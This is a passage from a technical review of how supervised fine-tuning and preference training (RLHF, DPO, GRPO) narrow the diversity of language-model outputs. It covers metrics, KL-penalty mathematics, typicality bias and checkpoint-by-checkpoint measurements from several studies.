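The results also depend on the scoring formulas. The story formula multiplies the difference between two stories by both of their quality scores. If both scores rise from 0.6 to 0.8, their product rises from 0.36 to 0.64, so the stories could become 44% less different without lowering the result. Since the unadjusted variety of the stories fell sharply, their entire gain comes from higher quality scores, all given by a single judge model, GPT-4.1 mini. Readers who would rate the style of preference-tuned models lower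 than GPT-4.1 mini did might see no gain.

The formula for pairs of programs has a different flaw, because as printed it counts a working program and a broken one as fully different. Thirty-two copies of one working program therefore score 0, while 16 copies and 16 broken programs score 0.52. The story formula scores such mixed pairs 0, which fits the stated aim better.

### When one answer is enough

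Judging whether two pieces of advice differ is harder than judging whether two programs do. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) sort prompts into eight categories and define for each what counts as a functional difference, which is one that a user would find meaningful.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What counts as a difference |
|---|---|---|
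| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing should differ except wording |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | Another option |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Another method, with the same result |
| Open-ended problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Another solution or method |
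| Factual overview | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Other creative elements, such as genre, tone or structure |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Another point of view |

When a prompt has one correct answer, variety is a sign of guessing. Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4o factual questions, most of them obscure, five times each at a temperature of 1. It gave an average of 2.1 different answers per question, at most one of which could be right. A method that raises diversity on every prompt will make this worse.

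Each model is scored on five sampled answers per prompt. A judge model receives the definition for the prompt's category and decides, for each pair of answers, whether someone who had read one would find the other redundant. The score is the number of groups left after joining all redundant pairs. Joining can understate variety, because if the first answer matches the second and the second matches the third, all three count as one group even if the first and third differ.

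Jain and colleagues checked the judges against 22 people, who compared 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers. Across all categories, the judges' verdicts had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary. This advantage disappears in creative writing, where the judges' correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, embedding distance reached 0.79, and the people agreed with each other least. Each category had only 15 pairs, so the figures for any single category are rough.

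They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further, with a reward model scoring eight fresh answers to each prompt. One set of runs used DPO on the best and worst of the eight. The other used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with those of the others in its group. The prompts came from UltraFeedback or from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. These are the average numbers of functionally different answers out of five, at a temperature of 1 and with the lower of two betas for each method:

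| Model | One correct answer | Open-ended problem | Factual overview | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.45 | 2.68 | 2.00 | 2.51 | 1.78 |
| DPO, WildChat | 3.43 | 3.60 | 2.70 | 3.31 | 2.22 |
| GRPO, WildChat | 4.00 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| GRPO, UltraFeedback | 3.94 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2.58 | 1.51 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that functional diversity does not necessarily collapse, and DPO on WildChat supports this, since it increased diversity in all four open-ended categories. But GRPO on the same prompts removed variety that users want, leaving barely more than one distinct answer to open-ended problems and factual questions. DPO on UltraFeedback also cut the number of distinct answers to open-ended problems from 2.68 to 1.02. All three runs in the table, including GRPO on WildChat, more than doubled the number of conflicting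 answers to questions with one correct answer, where users don't want variety.

The models' answers also did not always improve when they became less varied. Reward scores generally rose, but scores from a judge with a checklist for each prompt did not always rise with them. Jain and colleagues call the experiments exploratory, and GPT-4o was the only judge of diversity. Meta had also already trained the starting model on preferences, which may have reduced its variety. The table therefore shows the effect of further preference training, which could be quite different from the effect of the first round.

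### Variety compared with people

More variety isn't always better, even among acceptable answers. A model that simulates survey respondents should give conflicting answers about as often as real people do. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this with the collision probability *C*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They divide the model's value by the human one:

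$$R=\frac{C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{human}}}$$

The model is too narrow if the ratio *R* is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three options, the probability that two people agree is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A model that chooses the same options 80%, 15% and 5% of the time has a collision probability of 0.665, so *R* is 0.665 / 0.38 = 1.75. One divided by the collision probability gives an effective number of choices, much like the Vendi score. This number is 2.6 for the people and 1.5 for the model.

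The ratio compares only the amount of variety, so a model that split 20%, 30% and 50% over those options would have a perfect *R* of 1 even though it reversed the majority opinion. Skobelev and colleagues separately report how closely the two distributions match.

They tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma series and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. On three large opinion surveys, with prompts that described a respondent's demographic group, three of the models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had a ratio close to 1. For programming problems, they compared the structure of the models' programs with that of accepted human solutions. Both Gemma models were again too narrow, but both Qwen models were too varied, including Qwen3.5-4B, which had been too narrow on the surveys.

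The objection that opened this section applies to the finding about code. All the human programs were correct, but the models' programs only had to be syntactically valid Python, so some of the models' extra variety may come from mistakes.

Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys, although smaller amounts of data at first made Qwen3.5-2B much too narrow. Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap between the human distribution *p* and the model's distribution *q*:

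$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The proof treats a collision as an event involving a pair of answers. The probability of any event can differ between two distributions by at most their total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality bounds by the square root of half the KL divergence. The divergence for pairs is twice that for single answers, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence.

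Supervised fine-tuning minimizes this divergence from its training data, so with enough human data the model's answers must approach the variety of human answers. Preference optimization instead targets the reference distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β). More preference data brings the model closer to that target, which may be much narrower than the range of answers people give.

### Emotional arcs and openings

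The objection about errors depends on researchers being able to tell harmless narrowing from harmful narrowing. In fiction, the usual measures may miss the harmful kind. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, examines the emotional arcs of stories and the types of opening they use. Both became less varied even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. Researchers usually judge such methods by variety of wording or embedding distance, and a method can do well on those measures even if every story begins in the same way. The paper tentatively attributes the loss of variety to preference data that implicitly favour certain patterns, which training then amplifies.

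Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, give more detailed evidence of a similar kind. They cut off human stories partway through and had four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue them: the base model, then the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. They measured, among other things, how unevenly a story moves between topics from sentence to sentence, since good fiction tends to dwell on something and then jump. For stories from *The New Yorker*, this unevenness averaged 0.105 in the human endings, 0.096 in the base model's and 0.089 after supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it was about 22% below the human level. Sentences conveying conflict and surprise also became less common, and neutral ones more common. Differences in style between *The New Yorker*, a set of workshop stories and a public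 fiction site were more than 90% smaller in the final model's continuations than in the human texts.

These results are hard to explain as the removal of errors. If training only cut nonsense, variation should start above the level of edited, published fiction and fall towards it. On topic movement, the base model started below that level and training moved it further below. However, none of the measures compares several continuations of the same opening, so they cover variation within a story or between stories rather than per-input diversity. Part of the drop came before any preference training, at a step where the prompt format also changed.

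This kind of loss is compatible with the gains that Jain and colleagues found for DPO. Under their definition, two stories can count as different if they differ in key creative elements such as genre or point of view. A model could therefore score five out of five by writing a ghost story, a romance, a western, a fable and a war story, even if all five open with the weather and end in quiet acceptance.

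## Why preference training concentrates probability

Preference training can narrow a model's answers even when the comparisons are accurate and the training works perfectly. The optimal model includes the factor exp(reward/β), which at common values of β turns a modest majority among annotators into near-certainty.

### Two answers

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work through the case of two answers. Suppose that a share *p* of people prefer A to B. A reward model that fits these choices exactly has σ(*r*_A − *r*_B) = *p*, so the gap between the rewards is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Inserting this gap into the solution cancels *Z*(*x*) and leaves the odds

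$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A)}{\pi^{*}(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 60% of people prefer A to B and the reference model gives both equal probability, the odds of A over B after training are 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1, A gets 60% of the probability, the same as its share of the votes. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and A gets 98%. The table gives A's probability for other majorities, with the same reference model.

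| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Slocum and colleagues put the usual weight on the KL penalty in RLHF and DPO at 0.01 to 0.1. With no penalty, the optimal model would always give the answer with the highest reward, even if only 51% of people preferred it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse.

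These figures assume rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. The solution depends only on the ratio of reward to beta, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling beta. A training program that rescales its rewards therefore also changes how strongly the penalty acts.

They also assume that the reward model has learned the true 60%. Many datasets contain only one label per pair, which can't be distinguished from unanimous agreement, so a reward model fitted to that pair alone would make the reward gap infinite. A reward model reaches an estimate of 60% only by generalising over many similar pairs, and one that memorised individual labels would concentrate probability more than the table shows.

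### Synonyms and contested opinions

Many word choices hardly matter to readers. If people have no strong preference between two synonyms, the Bradley-Terry model gives each a probability near one half, yet Slocum and colleagues expect the optimal model to use one of them nearly all the time. Whether it does depends on the strength of the preference and on beta. An exact tie leaves the reference model's proportions unchanged. A 51% preference becomes 60% at a beta of 0.1, which keeps most of the variety, but 98% at a beta of 0.01. Slocum and colleagues also report that words ChatGPT favours have become far more common in academic writing since its release. This fits the theory, but other stages of training could also explain it.

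The effect is much larger for contested opinions. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes. With more than two answers, the formula raises each answer's share of first choices to the power 1/β, if a single set of rewards can describe everyone's choices. If β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to give each answer, the optimal model would give one of the three minority answers about once in 23,000 attempts, although 45% of people chose them.

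The same arithmetic applies to problem-solving. Slocum and colleagues consider a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. At a beta of 0.1, only 1.7% of the optimal model's attempts would use coordinates. If only coordinates can solve the problem, the model would have a 24% chance of using them at least once in 16 attempts, while a model that kept the 60/40 split would almost always do so.

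Concentration can also help. Annotators disagree on about 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, according to Slocum and colleagues. Much of this disagreement may be random error, in which case siding with the majority cancels out individual mistakes.

### Preference collapse

Even a beta of 1 reproduces the annotators' proportions only if the reference model gives both responses equal probability. If 60% of people prefer A but the reference model makes B nine times as likely as A, the optimal odds of A are 1.5 divided by 9, a probability of only 14%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this bias persists even with a perfect reward model. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model gives nearly all the probability to one response, the trained model does the same, and minority preferences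 have almost no effect.

Slocum and colleagues focus mainly on the exponent 1/β, and Xiao and colleagues on the reference probabilities. Both appear in the same formula. A higher β exaggerates majority preferences less but gives the reference model's own preferences more influence.

To see how often the extreme case arises, Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt and compared their probabilities. The reference models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, usually gave nearly all the probability to one of the two, while the reward models' preferences were spread more evenly. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length cause this. If each token has a probability of one half, an answer ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely. The result is therefore weak evidence about which opinions a model favors. A model could recommend tea and coffee equally often, in hundreds of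 wordings each, and still give two individual sentences very different probabilities.

Their remedy, preference matching, starts from the distribution they want, in which each answer's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its reward. They look for a bonus *R*(π), added to the reward, that makes this distribution optimal. For answers with probabilities π_i and rewards *r_i*, the objective is the sum of π_i(*r_i* + *R*(π_i)). At the maximum,

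$$r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)+\lambda=0$$

where λ enforces that the probabilities sum to one. In the desired distribution, *r_i* equals log π_i plus a constant. The derivative of π*R*(π) must therefore be −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The terms with *C*₁ and *C*₂ add only a constant to the objective, so they don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π over the model's answers is the entropy. Preference matching therefore maximizes reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy and no reference model.

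Using this objective directly produced gibberish. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses among at each step, was about 2,344, compared with 7 after standard RLHF. This happened because nonsense strings far outnumber sensible ones. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If a billion of these were sensible, they would need rewards about 88 higher than the nonsense to get even half the probability, whereas an advantage of 3 is enough to win 95% of comparisons.

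Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to answers to which the reference model assigns enough probability, and the usual KL penalty to the rest. They measured how far each trained model's relative preference between two sampled answers diverged from the reward model's. At a beta of 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. At a beta of 0.1, which is closer to common practice, the best setting for Llama-2-7B reduced it only from 1.53 to 1.33.

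A closer match with the reward model did not clearly increase variety. In the Llama-2-7B runs at a beta of 1, the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while average answer length rose from 108 to 254. These entropies are probably averages per token, since they are too small to be totals for whole answers. The total entropy per answer may therefore have risen, because the answers got longer. None of the metrics compares the content of several answers to the same prompt.

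### Reverse and forward KL

Another explanation blames the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. For a target distribution *p* and a model *q*, the two directions are

$$\text{reverse: }D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right],\qquad \text{forward: }D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right]$$

Reverse KL averages over the model's answers, so it heavily penalises the model for giving answers that are very unlikely under the target distribution. It penalises the model less for leaving out good answers. Forward KL averages over the target's answers and heavily penalises omissions. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering (or mass-covering), where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

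Suppose the target gives 49% to a comic story, 49% to a tragic one and 2% to a confused mixture. A narrow model gives them 98%, 1% and 1%, and a broad one gives a third to each. The narrow model scores slightly better on reverse KL (0.63 against 0.68), while the broad one scores much better on forward KL (0.32 against 1.58). A model that matched the target exactly would score zero in both directions, so the choice of direction matters only if the model can't match it exactly.

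The RLHF penalty has the reverse form, with the reference model in place of *p*. Some researchers therefore suspected that it caused the loss of variety and proposed replacing it, including in variants of DPO. Xiao and colleagues had already found that other divergences in the same family (*f*-divergences) leave the reference model's bias in place.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) disputes the explanation more directly. Maximizing the RLHF objective minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the model to π*. If the model is flexible enough to match π*, this divergence reaches zero, mode-seeking no longer matters, and any narrowness in the result comes from π* itself.

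In the first version of the paper, from 2025, GX-Chen and colleagues state that coverage of the modes depends mainly on beta and on the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities, rather than on the type of KL. For the usual penalty, their argument rests on the log-odds of any two answers under the optimum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

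GX-Chen and colleagues describe a beta of 0.001 as common. At that value, if the reference model gives two answers equal probability, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus with an equally small weight has the same effect. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same solution to prove that every answer keeps a non-zero probability if the reference model gives it one, and infers that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never be sampled in practice.

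When two answers have equal rewards, as correct answers to a mathematics problem usually do, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of beta. If one correct method was 15 times as likely as another before training, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, beta determines which one dominates. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1, with log reference probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The two are equally likely at a beta of 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The rarer, higher-reward answer is more likely only when beta is below this value.

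A forward KL penalty has a different optimum. Setting the derivative to zero as before gives

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where Λ is a number larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty does not, in general, minimize a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so its reputation for covering modes does not carry over.

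However, under this formula, the direction of the KL penalty matters substantially in the earlier 60/40 example. With forward KL, the less popular answer B gets 11% at a beta of 0.1 and 1.2% at 0.01, compared with 1.7% and practically nothing under the usual reverse KL penalty. Both penalties concentrate probability, but for small betas B's share falls roughly in proportion to beta under forward KL and exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL. The same beta may not be equally strict under both penalties, so this comparison doesn't show which would work better once tuned. It does suggest that the first version understated the role of direction. In the abstract of the 2026 version, GX-Chen and colleagues list the type of penalty, its strength, the rewards and the reference model among the factors that jointly determine the optimum.

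The log-odds equation also suggests a correction, which GX-Chen and colleagues call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For each batch of sampled answers, the program takes all those whose reward exceeds a threshold and picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, *z*, as an anchor. It then replaces each good answer's reward with

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

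MARA gives rarer good answers a bonus that exactly offsets their lower reference probability, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-1.7B with chat prompts from WildChat. MARA scored 4.14 with the reverse penalty and 4.62 with the forward one on a measure that counts functionally distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the forward version shows much sign of a gain. Neither version was better than GRPO in embedding distance.

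### Typicality bias

So far, the rewards have reflected only what people value. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators also favour familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily processed statements as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference typicality bias, and they model it by adding a term for the answer's log-probability. For a given prompt, the reward is then

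$$r(y)=u(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\epsilon$$

Here *u* is the answer's true value, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Inserting this into the solution of the penalised objective gives

$$\pi^{*}(y)\propto e^{u(y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

The exponent γ = 1 + α/β is greater than 1 whenever α is positive. Among equally good answers, the optimum is therefore narrower than the reference model, as if the temperature for whole answers were lowered to 1/γ. Without the bias, answers with equal rewards would keep the proportions they have in the reference model.

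Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

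The result is evidence of a bias towards likely text, but one of two equally correct answers may still be clearer or better organised, and that answer may also be more likely under a base model. Some of the estimated bias could therefore be a justified preference for good writing.

The size of the effect is even less certain. With an α of 0.57 and a beta of 0.1, γ is 6.7, enough to turn a 60/40 split between two equally good jokes into 94/6. But Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If "per token" means an average, as it usually does, α must be divided by 100 for a 100-token answer. γ is then about 1.06, and the 60/40 split becomes only 61/39, or 65/35 with a beta of 0.01.

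Skobelev and colleagues point out that a perfectly estimated reward can preserve annotators' taste for conventional answers. More data would make the estimate of that taste more precise but would not remove the bias.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, which they call verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five with their probabilities. If training has made the model give the most typical response to each request, it answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but the most typical answer to a request for a distribution is a plausible distribution, which should contain several different jokes.

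They tested this on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which continued poems. The score is the mean embedding distance as a percentage:

| Version and request | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning, one poem per request | 20.8% |
| After DPO, one poem per request | 10.8% |
| After DPO, several poems with probabilities | about 30% |

Verbalized sampling kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity, while ordinary requests kept less than a quarter. The model could still write varied poems after DPO, since changing the prompt brought back much of the variety. The largest drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, so typicality bias in preference data can't have caused it.

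Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers at once. A model that writes five jokes in one reply has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them. In Zhang and colleagues' human evaluation, raters scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For jokes, separate requests scored 1.83, a plain request for a list scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities, scored 3.01. Asking for probabilities seemed to help more with poems (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, in the same order) and stories (2.74, 2.76 and 3.06).

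*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model for probabilities along with its answers had little advantage over a plain request for all answers. The paper used simple questions with many valid answers and measured coverage, the percentage of those answers that a model gave in up to 100 attempts. Adding probabilities to the request raised coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o. With the prompt that Zhang and colleagues originally proposed, coverage rose from 83.0% to 89.3% for Llama and from 76.3% to 77.6% for GPT-4o, but remained below that of the plain request for both models.

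Zhang and colleagues report that the basic version of their method lowered the quality of creative writing in some models, though less in larger ones. The larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones.

### The optimum and actual training runs

The two-answer formula, the bias from the reference model and the log-odds equation are mathematical results about the optimum. They assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. The exponent γ also follows mathematically if rewards contain the typicality term, but the size of α is an empirical estimate. Real training runs can stop before reaching the optimum or concentrate probability more than the optimum does.

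The chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues seems to have stopped well short of the optimum. The score for distinct answers was 4.01 before GRPO and 3.96 after, a difference far smaller than the standard errors. Embedding distance did fall modestly, from 0.220 to 0.193. Developers can also stop a run early on purpose, which Xiao and colleagues expect to reduce the bias from the reference model but not remove it, because training still moves the model towards a biased optimum.

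In another experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally during training. At the optimum, the two numbers would keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Training concentrated probability further than that, and all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which was already more likely in the reference model. A run that settled on 2 would have reversed that order, which the theorem rules out at the optimum. Most runs with MARA kept both numbers.

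A simplified example shows how training can favour one of two equally good answers. Suppose each answer has one adjustable score, and the probabilities are proportional to *e* raised to the scores. A basic reinforcement learning step changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the model gives "1" 30% of the time, "2" 10% of the time and a badly formatted answer 60% of the time. If "1" and "2" each earn a reward of 1 and the badly formatted answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.4. The score of "1" rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 units and that of "2" by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the gap between their probabilities widens. A strong penalty would counteract this, but a weak one may not. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, also attributes such collapse,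 under idealised learning dynamics, to the goal of maximizing expected reward rather than to too little exploration or too weak a penalty.

Limits on what the model can represent may also concentrate probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks where an answer is either valid or not, and a model that cannot exactly reproduce the reference distribution restricted to valid answers. Suppose the best available choices are a broad model with 95% valid answers and a KL divergence of 1 from the reference, and a narrow one with 99.5% valid answers and a divergence of 5. At a beta of 0.1, the penalised objective is 0.85 for the broad model and 0.495 for the narrow one. At a beta of 0.001, it is 0.949 and 0.990, so the narrow model scores higher. This is the mode-seeking behaviour described in textbooks, which GX-Chen and colleagues set aside by assuming a flexible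 model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* offers it as a qualitative prediction, and how much it contributes in large language models is still an open question.

The formulas probably describe DPO runs least reliably. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF in theory, but it trains only on the answers in its dataset and can move probability to answers outside it (likelihood displacement). Even if the odds between A and B approach 1.5^(1/β), they don't determine how much probability goes to other answers.

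## How much diversity each training stage removes

Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, can also reduce the diversity of a model's answers. To measure how much diversity each stage removes, researchers save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after every stage, sample several answers to the same prompts from each copy, and compare their diversity scores.

### RLHF on Reddit summaries

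Most later work starts from the comparison by Kirk and colleagues. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on TL;DR summaries and trained a reward model on the human comparisons. They then used the reward model to train the fine-tuned model further with PPO and, separately, to pick the best of 16 summaries written by the fine-tuned model without PPO.

RLHF sharply reduced LLaMA's per-input diversity on EAD and embedding distance, while NLI diversity hardly changed. The exact scores that Kirk and colleagues print are for OPT, an older model family from Meta, which they trained in a similar way on parts of the TL;DR data. These are the scores for the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters:

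| Measure | Per-input, supervised | Per-input, RLHF | Across-input, supervised | Across-input, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| NLI diversity | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

At an embedding distance of 0.06, the 16 summaries of a post are nearly copies of one another. Embedding distance fell by between 69% and 74% in the four smaller OPT models. Unlike in LLaMA, NLI diversity also fell in all five OPT models, as one would expect if the summaries had become so alike that they entailed each other.

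The evidence on across-input diversity is much weaker. LLaMA's scores fell slightly after RLHF, and Kirk and colleagues believe this is the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes answers to different prompts more alike. In OPT, however, embedding distance fell from 0.73 to 0.63 in the smallest model and did not fall in the largest.

With best-of-16 sampling, LLaMA's across-input diversity was similar to or higher than the supervised model's on EAD and embedding distance, so the reward model alone can't explain the drop under RLHF. Best-of-16 sampling may preserve diversity partly because it can't concentrate probability very far. An answer can win only if it is among the 16 samples, so its probability can rise at most 16-fold, for example from 0.1% to 1.6%. PPO has no such limit. Comparing per-input diversity would test this explanation better, but Kirk and colleagues give per-input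 scores only for the supervised and RLHF models.

### What RLHF gained in return

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with human-written ones, using Reddit posts and news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, which the models had not trained on. Best-of-16 did best on both, followed by RLHF and then the supervised model. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so RLHF summarised unfamiliar text better than the supervised model but was no more robust to the change.

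A human check of 25 texts per dataset, with two labellers each, supports the judge only loosely. On Reddit posts, the labellers preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 48% of the time and the supervised summary 40% of the time. On news, the figure was 30% for both. With so few texts, these percentages could easily be off by 20 points.

The case for RLHF is stronger in instruction following, where Kirk and colleagues tested the models released with AlpacaFarm. RLHF beat both alternatives on every test set. Its advantage in generalisation was clearest on requests that combine several steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. But Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in these models' diversity in initial tests, for which they give no figures. Their well-known finding of a diversity loss comes from their summarisation experiments.

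Kirk and colleagues also tried to trade quality for diversity by varying beta. In theory, a higher beta preserves more variety, but in their summarisation runs it lowered per-input diversity and generally made the summaries worse. They don't explain why. The runs may have ended far from the optimum, even though the reward in their main experiments had levelled off. Raising beta therefore can't be assumed to increase diversity in practice.

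Since the study compares RLHF only with the supervised model, it can't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

In 2026, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity across the whole training sequence, using 13 checkpoints from the Olmo 3 family, all with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model. Three are Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and three are Instruct models, which answer directly. Both lines go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The other six, called RL-Zero, were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

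Each checkpoint wrote 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 on 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts per task. For the Think models, Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning and scored only the final answers. The table shows embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the tasks:

| Line | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
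|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

After supervised fine-tuning, diversity was 62 points below the base model's in Think and 38 points below it in Instruct. DPO removed another 4 points in Think and 23 in Instruct. However, Instruct's supervised training started from Think's supervised checkpoint, where diversity had already fallen to 38%, so this stage *raised* diversity by 24 points. DPO then removed nearly all of that gain.

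The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the embedding distances for summarisation, instruction following and creative writing:

| Task | Base | Think, supervised | Think, DPO | Instruct, supervised | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.168 | 0.159 | 0.268 | 0.202 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.223 | 0.075 |
| News (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.282 | 0.083 |
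| Open-ended instructions (Alpaca) | 0.319 | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.120 |
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.172 | 0.154 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.276 | 0.225 |

Reinforcement learning changed these distances only slightly, and both lines ended at about 0.20 for stories. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, both final models kept only about 22% of the base model's distance.

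### What DPO gave for the lost variety

The Instruct line also shows how much DPO raised win rates while reducing diversity. GPT-4.1 mini judged the wins by comparing each summary with a reference summary and each other answer with the base model's answer.

| Task | Change in embedding distance at DPO | Win rate before DPO | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | −25% | 72% | 70% |
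| News (CNN/DailyMail) | −66% | 20% | 95% |
| News (XSum) | −71% | 52% | 94% |
| Open-ended instructions | −29% | 49% | 74% |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −32% | 84% | 93% |
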